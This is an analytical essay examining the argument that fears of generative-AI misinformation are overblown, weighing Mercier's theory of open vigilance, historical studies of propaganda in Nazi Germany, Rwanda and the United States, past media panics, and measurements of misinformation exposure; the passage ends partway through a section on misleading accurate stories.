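# The argument from media history that fears of AI misinformation are overblown

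## The claim and the theory of belief behind it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians, journalists and many AI researchers warned that such systems would flood public life with misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. A group of social scientists answered that the warnings were overblown. They argued that people are hard to persuade, that falsehoods were plentiful and easy to produce long before chatbots, and that similar alarms about earlier new media had proved exaggerated.

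Three researchers often argue this side of the debate. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, studies how people evaluate what others tell them. Sacha Altay, at the University of Zurich, works on misinformation and trust in news. Felix Simon, at the Oxford Internet Institute, works on AI in journalism and politics. The three made their case together in a short commentary, *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023).

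They were responding to commentators who that year predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a public no longer able to know what was true. Brookings noted in *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* that many expected a "disinformation nightmare" in 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a later paper by Simon and Altay (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites a large survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

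The 2023 commentary deals with mass-produced articles, pictures and recordings, which their makers must then put in front of an audience. Mercier's theory of belief has different implications for conversation with a chatbot, because the audience is already present and the chatbot can answer objections.

### Quantity, quality and personalisation

Simon, Altay and Mercier answer the fear of a flood of AI misinformation by pointing out that more misinformation does harm only if somebody sees it. They reason that extra supply raises consumption only where supply was short or some demand was unmet, and they find neither. Inventing a story already took very little effort, and many false posts go unread. Anyone who wants a false story about vaccines or a stolen election can find one, and such readers hardly care about the details as long as the story supports the broad narrative they favor. Heavy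 consumers of misinformation differ from other people in what they look for, since they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. As a rough comparison, conspiracy theories are easy to find online almost everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. This is only a correlation, but a theory based on supply alone would not predict it.

The other limit is attention, as Mercier illustrated in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A propagandist can hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook takes a lot of money, and perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will read to the end. Generative AI reduces the cost of writing the piece but not the difficulty of getting people to read it. The argument is weakest on topics where little else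 competes for attention, and Simon and Altay later accepted that AI content could have a stronger impact on such topics.

The 2023 commentary concedes that generative AI can give misinformation a professional look and the right tone, which experiments have found can make an online source more credible. But people had long been able to make convincing false pictures with Photoshop, and many producers of misinformation never took the trouble, perhaps because polish can make a message seem less authentic. Fact-checkers struggle less with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that did not happen, than with cheapfakes, such as a cropped photograph or a real video with a false caption. If crude material is already effective, realism adds little. Simon and Altay argue that the source matters more. They say a poor smartphone video from the BBC will have more impact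 than a flawless one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

In 2023 the three pointed out that AI would improve the quality of reliable news as well. Since people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before the net effect favoured misinformation. By 2025 Simon and Altay had come to assume that cheap, high-quality production would help misinformation producers proportionally more, because newsrooms have reputations to lose and use the tools cautiously. That advantage is still far short of 20 to 100 times, but the later version of the argument relies more on demand and on trust in sources.

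Better fakes might also do damage without fooling anyone, through the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier again think the technology is secondary. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT, and they think whether such a denial succeeds depends mostly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it. They accept that there is limited evidence that the tactic works for politicians.

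Some people fear that AI will perfect microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to different people according to data about them, by writing a different message for every voter. The 2023 reply is that an advertiser must still pay to reach each recipient, that tailoring had shown small and uneven effects, and that language models held no direct information about their users. The last point has weakened the most. By 2025, as Simon and Altay acknowledge, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to store users' preferences, and models could guess a person's location or occupation from ordinary posts. Simon and Altay now relied on gatekeepers, arguing that no AI company had announced that it would let political actors reach users through its chatbot, and that many countries' laws would stand in the way. That may hold, but company policy and regulation can change much faster than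 human psychology.

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that the philosopher Peter Singer would presumably persuade far more people if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their particular counterarguments. If AI adds persuasive power anywhere, Mercier expects it to be in this kind of conversation. But he doubted that it would work at scale, because people have so little time to give. He also thought that a message tailored to one person would spread poorly, since the reader it convinces can't use it on friends with different tastes. The doubt about scale is a good objection to worries about tailored advertisements, but a weaker one to worries about chatbots that people choose to open.

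### Open vigilance

These replies rest on the theory in Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Its central term is open vigilance, his name for the mental checks people use to judge a message by what they already know, the arguments for it and its source. The most basic check is for plausibility. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the garden compares this with what they know about elephants and gardens, and doubts it.

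On its own, this check would stop people from changing their minds, but good arguments and trust can overcome it. In experiments with short logic problems that most people get wrong, participants who hear the correct demonstration change their minds quite easily, even when they had felt certain. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has a reason to hide it, so a sensible person believes a brother about most things but ignores what he says during a poker game. Without a good argument or trust, people change their views only a little. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that when participants estimate the length of the Nile and then learn what an equally informed person guessed, they shift about a third of the way toward that guess on average.

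Mass persuasion does poorly on these checks. The viewer of an advertisement cannot judge the sender's competence, suspects a conflict of interest and gets no argument of any length. Viewers can judge only whether the message is plausible, so they accept messages that fit what they already think. Mercier interprets Nazi propaganda the same way. But the theory has always allowed that a face-to-face discussion with a trusted, well-informed person can change minds.

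To explain why people would have evolved this way, Mercier borrows an argument from the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average. If listening mostly brought harm, listeners would evolve to stop, much as cave animals lose their sight. Some gazelles leap on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can rely on the display because a sick or injured gazelle could not perform it. Mercier assumes that our distant ancestors were closer to chimpanzees, which generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, and that humans could safely accept more from one another only as they became better at checking it. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned suspicion.

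Wiblin objected that none of this happened in a world of mass media. Evolved taste once guided people to good food, but now it leads them to crisps. Mercier agreed that the mismatch exists but disputed its size. Even most overweight people, he said, exceed their calorie needs by only about 10 percent, despite almost unlimited cheap food. He also argued that nearly all people who doubt vaccines or believe in a stolen election have heard the accurate version and rejected it, so their main error is excessive distrust. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay that gives this some support. It covered 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, and found that people were good at spotting false news but tended to be too sceptical of true news. Still, a person who wrongly rejects a vaccine out of distrust is no better off than one who does so out of gullibility, and a campaign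 that spreads doubt can succeed through distrust alone.

### Beliefs that people profess and seldom act on

Mercier explains why such careful people still spread wild rumours by distinguishing intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold with equal confidence but which have little effect on what they do. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents has an intuitive belief in a conspiracy and is likely to keep quiet out of fear. By contrast, people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 announce it in public, with no apparent worry that such a ruthless agency might come after them. Millions of people spread the "Pizzagate" rumour that there was a child sex ring in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, published by Upworthy Science, recounts that one man went there with a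 rifle to free the children.

Such beliefs can benefit the people who hold them. A conspiracy theorist enjoys the sense of knowing what others have missed and gains standing among fellow believers. Making outrageous claims may even prove loyalty, since a recruit who has alienated everyone else has only the group to rely on. In other cases, Mercier thinks the intuition came first and the doctrine later. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most of them without ever hearing of the Greek physicians whose theories supposedly made it popular. Opposition to vaccines appears in every society, but the stated reasons vary from autism to sterility to the old fear that smallpox inoculation would turn the patient into a cow. If the intuition does come first, adding or removing a particular false story would have little effect.

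Wiblin suggested to Mercier that it was a bait-and-switch to exempt silly beliefs from the charge of gullibility because nobody acts on them. Mercier began his answer with "That's true," and said that vigilance relaxes when a belief has no consequences for its holder, even though such beliefs can have dramatic consequences for society. This matters because the fear about AI concerns society, and a false belief about an election or an energy policy has almost no consequences for the individual voter who holds it. On nuclear power, Mercier accepted that mistaken public fears had helped to close plants and that thousands had died from the coal pollution that followed. His defence is that no propagandist had to talk people into that fear, which seems to draw on an old disgust at invisible contamination. Mercier can therefore accept that false beliefs do a great deal of harm while denying that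 persuasion causes most of them.

### Can careful people still be deceived?

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* raises an anthropological objection. The reviewer accepts that people are discriminating but denies that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. If people readily accept claims that fit their existing views and plans, and defer to signs of expertise, a deceiver can make such claims and fake such signs. The book opens with a man who posed as a doctor, said he had lost his wallet and talked the young Mercier out of twenty euros. Mercier explains that once he had accepted the man as a doctor the rest followed, and that calling a respectable stranger a fraud is socially awkward. The reviewer takes this story to show that such tricks are common because every society has conventions that people hesitate to challenge, and some individuals who exploit them.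 Vigilance may even lead to more elaborate deception. On this point the reviewer draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who describes shamans competing to convince observers of their special powers with ever more impressive performances.

The two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about how often it fails, and arguments from evolution cannot settle that. The objection also applies more to cloned voices and invented experts, which rely on borrowed authority, than to false articles from unknown websites. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves list identity theft and scams among the problems that talk of mass misinformation may overshadow.

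Wiblin pressed the same objection with cases in which people act on a false belief and suffer for it. Most amateur day traders lose money, as do all but the earliest recruits to multilevel marketing schemes, in which sellers earn by recruiting further sellers. Mercier replied that day trading attracts people much as gambling does, without anyone having to persuade them. He gave a similar answer about useless medical treatments: sick people everywhere want to do something, and since most ailments pass by themselves, people credit the treatment. He was less sure about marketing schemes and astrology, and said more than once that he did not know how many people suffer serious harm. The marketing schemes look like the hardest case for him, because they spread through friends, and open vigilance involves relying on trust between friends.

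When asked for a systematic weakness in human judgement, Mercier said that people who hear a claim from many others often fail to notice that those others all got it from a single source, and so count one opinion many times. He added that experiments seldom produce the runaway cascades that economists' models predict, because every group contains enough stubborn people to break them. Even so, AI could plausibly exploit this weakness through many automated accounts that pass for independent people. The number of messages would then matter in a way that the argument about limited attention doesn't account for.

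### Why the fear would outrun the danger

Proponents of the theory attribute the fear among well-informed people partly to the third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described in 1983. This is the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced by media than oneself. A reader who sees through a false story assumes that less careful readers will not. When most people reason like this, they can each feel safe while worrying about everybody else. Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that this assumption of other people's gullibility helps to explain why people see misinformation as a threat, and Simon and Altay think the same may hold for AI. They cite an American study in which people expected to use ChatGPT more critically and ethically than others would. The effect could explain how fear becomes exaggerated, but it doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated,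 since people might overrate their own resistance and still be right about their neighbours.

The three researchers wrote in 2023 that excessive warnings can also do harm, by lowering trust in accurate news and in the institutions that produce it. Simon and Altay add that voters who keep hearing that AI corrupts elections may come to doubt honest results. The evidence is mixed. One study they cite found that alarming coverage of misinformation reduced trust in news on social media but increased trust in print. There is also some tension in claiming that false stories barely influence people but that warnings about them do. Simon and Altay seem aware of this, since they expect the effects of alarmism to be small as well. They also allow that the warnings may have done some good, and that overreacting to AI may on average do less harm than underreacting.

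### What the first version left out

In their 2023 commentary, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside a fourth common worry, that chatbots will accidentally misinform users through plausible errors. They thought people with little online experience would probably be misled, but saw no clear route from such mistakes to a serious risk for society. They drew mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media, and could not rule out larger harm elsewhere. In a footnote they mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then feed them misinformation, but they called this "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it.

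Simon, McBride and Altay's magazine article *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) covered the 2024 campaigns. The Knight Institute paper then returned to these gaps, though still mainly for democracies. In it, Simon and Altay answer six arguments: the earlier three about quantity, quality and personalisation, and three more about the use of chatbots as a source of news, the fear that realistic fakes will leave people unsure what is real, and human-AI relationships. They respond to the worry about chatbots' errors by pointing out that friends and relatives also get things wrong and that people cope. If people become unsure what is real, Simon and Altay expect them to rely more on sources they already trust.

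Simon and Altay reply that AI companions could sway elections only if close bonds with AI became common and an artificial friend persuaded better than a human one. They regard intense attachments as outliers so far, though they expect more of them, and note that users who grow fond of a chatbot still know it is artificial. They compare these attachments with romantic relationships, which are among the closest people form. Couples tend to share political views mainly because people choose partners who agree with them. Where partners do converge, shared circumstances such as children or a mortgage may explain it as well as argument does. Simon and Altay therefore ask why a chatbot would change someone's politics if a spouse cannot.

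The comparison between AI and spouses is weaker than it looks, because persuasion is hard to detect in couples who agreed from the start. Few spouses also set out to convert each other with a ready answer to every objection, but an AI company, or someone with influence over it, might try to convert users this way. Simon and Altay concede that they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies, though they expect all but the subtlest attempts to come to light and provoke a backlash.

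Simon and Altay also accept growing evidence that conversation with a language model can change opinions. This fits Mercier's theory better than it fits the slogan that persuasion is hard, because a chatbot, unlike a poster, can answer objections with arguments. They suggest that models persuade by offering facts and targeted counterarguments, which should on average favour well-supported conclusions. But they add that a model can also cherry-pick facts to support a dubious conclusion.

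## What propaganda, partisan newspapers and past panics show

When Mercier and his colleagues first argued that people are hard to fool, objectors asked about the Germans who voted for Hitler. According to an article about his book in the online magazine UnHerd, Mercier went back to the evidence and concluded that neither Nazi propaganda nor Hitler's speeches won most people over. This is a bold claim, because the Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932, while Hitler toured the country with loudspeakers and a chartered plane. But unemployment soared in the same years, so we can't tell from the rise alone what effect the propaganda had. Researchers have therefore compared places that received a lot of propaganda with similar places that received little.

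### Hitler's speeches and German radio

In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) traced 455 public appearances that Hitler made between March 1927 and March 1933, before a total of at least 4.5 million people. They estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and towns, using the size of the electorate, the earlier Nazi vote, the distance to an airfield and other factors. Then they matched places within ten kilometres of a speech with more distant places that had been about equally likely to get one, and compared how the vote changed in each from one election to the next. Without this matching, his speeches would have seemed to reduce the Nazi vote, because he tended to speak in populous areas where the party was doing less well anyway.

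Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero, measured as a share of eligible voters, and few were statistically distinguishable from zero. The one clear gain came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which Hitler still lost. An emergency decree had cut that campaign to six days, President Hindenburg stayed out of it, and Hitler flew to 21 appearances. In 1930, turnout fell by 2.4 points near his speeches, and the communists seem to have suffered most. Selb and Munzert connect this with Nazi violence against opponents.

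This is good evidence against the legend that Hitler was an irresistible orator, but it doesn't show that Nazi propaganda as a whole failed. The comparison measures what a speech added to everything else the party was doing, so it would miss any effect that was the same in the places Hitler visited and the places he didn't. Selb and Munzert think there was little effect of this kind, because the Nazis had poor access to the mass media and their national newspaper sold few copies. They also note that the speeches may have raised money or attracted new members.

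The finding that Hitler's speeches had little effect agrees with the first modern study of a campaign. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had seen Hitler's apparent influence, surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, before the American election of 1940. He feared that campaigns could manipulate the public at will, but found that this one mainly activated leanings that voters already had. American campaigns are often evenly matched, however, so each side's efforts may cancel the other's. Hitler campaigned far harder than his rivals, so the small effect of his speeches is stronger evidence that campaigns have limited influence.

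The evidence on radio is less favourable to Mercier. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used two abrupt changes in what German stations broadcast. Programmes were largely apolitical until 1929, when the government introduced political news biased in its favour and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in each locality from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters, then compared changes in the vote between places with good and poor reception.

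Without radio, the Nazis would have won an estimated 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930, rather than the 18.2 percent they actually won. By March 1933, radio was helping them. If it had gone silent that January, they would have won an estimated 41.0 percent rather than 43.9. The difference is about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933, and it took only five weeks of broadcasts. These estimates come from a statistical model, and the Nazis were also arresting communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings during the second campaign. But radio had no such effect on outcomes measured before the political broadcasts began, which makes it less likely that the results reflect existing political differences between places with good and poor reception.

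Adena and colleagues then studied radio's effect under the dictatorship on anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and on deportations of Jews, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both, above all in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which they measured partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. It reduced both where the population had lived beside a sizeable Jewish community without such a history. Broadcasts that merely signalled that persecution would go unpunished would have given nobody a reason to persecute less, so the reductions are hard to explain unless at least some listeners were judging the message itself.

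This is close to what the theory of open vigilance predicts, because people accepted what fitted their existing views and recoiled from what didn't. But Mercier also argues that people seldom act on the wild beliefs they profess, and here propaganda that appealed to an old prejudice led people to denounce their neighbours. Radio's effect also depended heavily on who controlled it, since the same transmitters held the Nazis back in 1930 and helped them in 1933.

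### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Few people read newspapers, and the popular radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others, almost at random. The authorities later prosecuted about 509,000 people for genocidal violence, and Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared the number prosecuted in each village with the village's RTLM coverage.

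Participation in the genocide was 12 to 13 percent higher where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between villages. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10 percent of participation, or some 51,000 people, to the station. A second station that didn't call for genocide had no such effect, so radio reception alone cannot explain the result. RTLM also seems to have had more influence where fewer people could read.

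Much of this influence was indirect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the broadcasts led 6,000 people to join militias in villages that could hear them, and another 16,000 to join through contact with neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. RTLM also told listeners that the new government wanted the killing and would not punish it. That was true, and some people may have acted on it without changing their opinion of the Tutsi. A defender of Mercier could therefore say that the broadcasts worked largely as credible information about what the authorities would allow. Even then, the harm was just as great, so a medium can evidently contribute to a catastrophe without deceiving its audience.

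Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, gives the station a smaller role. In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, he argues that the broadcasts matter "only when situated in a broader context of violence". This is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's figure, which measures what RTLM added once a genocide was under way. A later reanalysis gives more reason to doubt the figure. Good reception may not mean that people were listening, given what is known about Rwandans' radio habits, and including reception did not help the model predict violence in data held back from the calculation. The 10 percent is therefore uncertain and could be too high.

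### American newspapers and Father Coughlin

Evidence from genocides and dictatorships is a poor guide to democracies where many outlets compete. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, covers a closer case, American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. They compared how voting changed in counties where a newspaper had just opened or closed with how it changed in counties where none had. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of this effect came from the first newspaper in a market. But Republican and Democratic newspapers did not noticeably help their own parties, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects on the parties' shares of the vote.

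This is probably the best historical evidence for the sceptics. Many of these newspapers were openly partisan, and readers could choose one that suited them and discount what they read in the others. The study measures the effect of adding one more partisan voice to a market, which is also what most AI-written articles would do. It cannot show what would happen if a single voice dominated.

Tianyi Wang's *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021) examines the influence of Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose radio programme reached tens of millions of Americans in the 1930s. Coughlin first supported Franklin Roosevelt and then turned against him. Like the studies of Germany and Rwanda, Wang's compares places where the terrain helped the radio signal with places where it hindered it. A one standard deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin reduced Roosevelt's vote share in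 1936 by about two percentage points. Wang found a similar result by comparing how the vote changed between 1932 and 1936, as Coughlin switched sides. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. Places that heard more of Coughlin in the late 1930s were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund.

Two points did not change the result in 1936, when Roosevelt won by a landslide, but they would decide many closer elections. The two American studies are easy to reconcile if trust matters most, since Coughlin had authority as a priest and years of loyal listeners, whereas a new party newspaper had to earn its readers' trust. Open vigilance would predict this difference, but Coughlin is still an exception to Mercier's rule that mass persuasion rarely works, because a broadcaster can evidently build the kind of trust that Mercier associates with personal acquaintance.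 This suggests that large numbers of anonymous AI-written articles may matter much less than a person or AI system that an audience has come to rely on.

Mercier uses only one of these cases, Nazi Germany, in his own argument. The research on Rwanda, American newspapers and Coughlin comes from economists who were studying the media in general, either years before the dispute over AI or separately from it. Simon, Altay and Mercier's joint commentary instead places the fear of AI misinformation in a long line of panics about new technology.

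### The argument from past panics

The best-known story of a media panic dates from 30 October 1938, when the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly through mock news bulletins. The next day's newspapers reported that terrified listeners had fled their homes. In *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers largely invented the mass panic. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2 percent of those who answered said they were listening to the play. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio, which gave them a motive to make it look irresponsible.

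The psychologist Hadley Cantril later gave the story scholarly support by estimating that the play had frightened about a million people. Pooley and Socolow object that his figures relied on a survey taken six weeks later, after all the publicity, and that they counted people who had merely felt "disturbed" or "excited". Some listeners certainly were frightened, but the episode shows how readily people believe that a new medium has overwhelmed everybody else, as the third-person effect would suggest. It is also awkward for the sceptics, because the tale of the panic was itself misinformation that trusted newspapers spread and educated people repeated for decades.

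*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) offers a general explanation of why such alarms recur. Orben, a psychologist, begins with the paediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared them to alcoholics. People had similar fears about novels in the eighteenth century, and later about television and social media.

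In Orben's account, a panic starts when people see a new technology as a force that affects everyone in the same way and that nobody can stop. They link it to a problem that already worries them, usually one affecting other people, such as the young. Politicians gain attention by taking up the fear, but leave it to scientists to find the answer. The scientists treat the technology as wholly new, so they have no theory to build on and repeat questions that their predecessors asked about the last one. Their results come too slowly to guide policy. By then the public is worrying about a newer technology, and the cycle starts again. Orben names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever.

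In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay apply this cycle to AI and elections and add other causes. AI companies benefit when people believe that their products are immensely, even dangerously, powerful. Journalists and officials defer to computer scientists on social questions outside their training. Bold predictions attract more attention and funding than cautious ones. Politicians who denounce a new technology can avoid harder arguments about inequality or reform. But they also list two reasonable grounds for alarm. Large technical systems become harder to change as they age, which is a reason to act early, and many people who defend democracy under hostile governments have already seen digital tools do real damage.

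Joshua Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, thinks social norms explain why photography kept its value as evidence even though manipulated images are almost as old as photography. *The philosophy of deepfakes* (2023), a summary of his research, includes an early example, a photomontage that Eugène Appert produced in 1871. It purports to show the massacre of Dominican friars from Arcueil on the route d'Italie in Paris.

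As Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains, he reasons that anyone who learns something from a photograph relies not only on the camera but also on a community of photographers, editors and archivists who follow shared rules about what they may stage or alter. A deepfake breaks those rules, as Appert's montage did, but it need not destroy the practice that makes recordings trustworthy. The problem is then to get people to follow the rules, and better detection software is only part of the answer.

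The philosopher Don Fallis had earlier given a reason to worry that norms will not be enough. A video is good evidence of an event only if such a video is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. As convincing fakes become common, the two likelihoods get closer and each video, even a genuine one, carries less information. Norms can limit the damage when viewers know who made or checked a recording, since a press photographer who fakes a picture risks a career, but they do little for footage from a stranger. Trusted news organisations may therefore fare well, as Simon and Altay expect, while a genuine witness with a phone and no reputation finds it harder to be believed.

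### From past alarms to the present one

Even if earlier alarms were exaggerated, it doesn't follow that this one is. The inference would be fairly strong if someone had listed all the serious warnings about new media and found nearly all of them wrong, but nobody in this debate has done that. The usual examples are novels, radio serials and comics, which people remember because the fears now seem funny. A fuller list would also include cases where alarm was more justified, such as Nazi radio after 1933 and the Rwandan station RTLM.

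Orben's cycle of technology panics is little help in judging fears about political belief, because her cases mostly concern children's health and leisure. She also complains that research is too slow to settle the questions about one technology before the next arrives. If so, many panics ended because people lost interest, not because the fear was shown to be unjustified. Her work does show that a familiar kind of alarm is weak evidence of danger, since people would probably raise it whether or not the danger was real. That is a reason to judge the warnings by the evidence for them rather than by how widespread they are.

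People can also be right about a danger but wrong about how it works. When Hitler returned to public speaking in 1925, Bavaria and many other German states banned him from it because officials feared the effect of his speeches. Bavaria lifted its ban in 1927, after the party had done badly in several regional elections. If Selb and Munzert are right, the officials greatly overrated the effect of the speeches, though they were right that Hitler was dangerous. Similarly, evidence that AI-made articles persuade few people would not show that AI poses no threat to elections.

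Earlier alarms may also have helped to prevent the harm they predicted. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the media are broadly accurate because of a web of institutions, which adapted to photography and film even though both could always be manipulated. They expect journalists and fact-checkers to adapt again, for example by disclosing the use of AI and attaching records of origin to images. This is a sensible reply to predictions of collapse. But people adopt such rules because they think fakes are a problem worth solving, and worry about earlier fakes probably supplied some of that motive, though how much is unknown. To the extent that it did, the good outcome is partly a result of the alarm and cannot show that the alarm was needless.

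The three authors want stronger institutions, and they say that misinformation is rare in wealthy democracies because professionals work hard to keep it so. The weak point in their reply is the assumption that institutions will stay independent long enough to adapt. In 1933, a change of government put German broadcasting in Nazi hands within days, too quickly for it to develop new norms. Simon and Altay would probably agree that this is the greater danger, since they consider politicians' attacks on democracy a more serious threat than AI content. The German case suggests that the two threats can combine if a government or a company with political aims gains control of a system that millions of people already trust.

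Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* accepts that many fears are overblown but expects that AI may change the media in unprecedented ways. The historical precedents are reasonably close for mass-produced text and pictures. An AI-written article has to compete for readers, as a new partisan newspaper did, and a deepfake raises much the same questions about its source as Appert's montage did.

A chatbot can converse with millions of people at once, which no medium in these historical studies could do. Neither Coughlin's broadcasts nor a newspaper could answer an objection when someone raised it. In Rwanda, local leaders who had listened to RTLM held those conversations themselves, recruiting others in person.

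## What people see and what happened in elections

Researchers who track what Americans watch and read have found that most of them see very little misinformation. The sceptics' case depends heavily on these measurements, because propaganda can persuade only the people it reaches. Most of the data predate ChatGPT. They cover television, websites and social media, so they don't show what people hear from chatbots in private.

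### How much misinformation people consume

Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, used panels that recorded Americans' use of television, computers and phones between 2016 and 2018. News of every kind, mostly on television, took up about 14 percent of the time people spent on media. Websites known for fabricated stories took up 0.15 percent of media time, or about 1 percent of the time spent on news.

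Exposure on social media was higher and very uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts with American voter records. About 5 percent of the political links that could have appeared in these people's feeds came from fake news sources. But 1 percent of the users accounted for 80 percent of that exposure, and the people most involved tended to be older, conservative and intensely interested in politics. Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed such research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that average exposure is low and concentrated among a fringe with strong motives to look for such material. They also warned that evidence from outside North America and Western Europe is far more limited.

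Later measurements vary with what researchers count. Ryan Moore and colleagues found that 26 percent of Americans visited an untrustworthy website during the 2020 campaign, down from 44 percent in 2016. But counting website visits misses pictures, which people can post without linking to anything. JungHwan Yang and colleagues examined political image posts on large public Facebook pages and groups in 2020 and judged 23 percent of them misleading. In 2025 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback sampled posts on contested subjects, such as health and migration, in four European countries. After weighting posts by how many people saw them, it found misinformation in about 20 percent of those on TikTok and 2 percent of those on LinkedIn. The Facebook and TikTok figures cover selected kinds of post, not all the news a person sees, but they come from the places where AI-made pictures and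 videos circulate.

Serious harm is also possible when the average is low, because some kinds of harm need only a few people. The Rwandan station RTLM seems to have worked largely through a limited number of local leaders, and a single man took a rifle to the Washington pizzeria. The sceptics reply that people on the fringe are already hostile to institutions when they find the false stories. That is plausible for most of them, but a steady supply of stories may still affect what an angry person decides to do.

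### The arithmetic behind "20 to 100 times"

Simon, Altay and Mercier used low exposure to calculate how much AI would have to favour misinformation before the news environment got worse. Let m be misinformation's share of the news people consume, so that reliable news makes up 1 − m. Suppose AI raises consumption of misinformation by a fraction a and consumption of reliable news by a fraction b. People then consume am more misinformation and b(1 − m) more reliable news. These amounts are equal when

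a / b = (1 − m) / m.

The ratio is 19 if m is 5 percent and 99 if m is 1 percent, which round to the range of 20 to 100. For example, if AI makes reliable news 1 percent more appealing, someone who reads 100 stories, 5 of them false, will read 0.95 more reliable stories. Misinformation would have to become 19 percent more appealing to add as many false ones.

The arithmetic is correct, but the test is lenient. If AI doubled the consumption of misinformation and raised that of reliable news by 10 percent, the same reader would see 5 more false stories and 9.5 more reliable ones. That counts as an improvement by that measure, even though the false share has risen from 5 percent to almost 9 percent. And if people have no more time for news, extra false stories must displace something else.

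The calculation also assumes that all items matter equally. If one false story does k times as much harm as one reliable story does good, the ratio becomes (1 − m) / km. If k is 10, misinformation's appeal would have to grow only 1.9 times as much as that of reliable news when m is 5 percent, and 9.9 times as much when m is 1 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of k. It could even be below 1, since many people who read false stories already believe them, and a story that changes nobody's mind does little harm. Settling the dispute therefore also requires evidence about persuasion.

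The share m depends on how misinformation is defined. Studies that classify whole websites count every story in a mainstream newspaper as reliable, even one that is accurate in every detail but misleads readers. If counting such stories as misinformation raised m to 20 percent, the ratio would fall to 4.

### Accurate stories that mislead

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how much this omission matters in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They first tested how reading various items about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, in experiments with more than 18,000 participants. They then used ratings from ordinary people and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links popular on Facebook in early 2021, and multiplied each prediction by the link's number of views.

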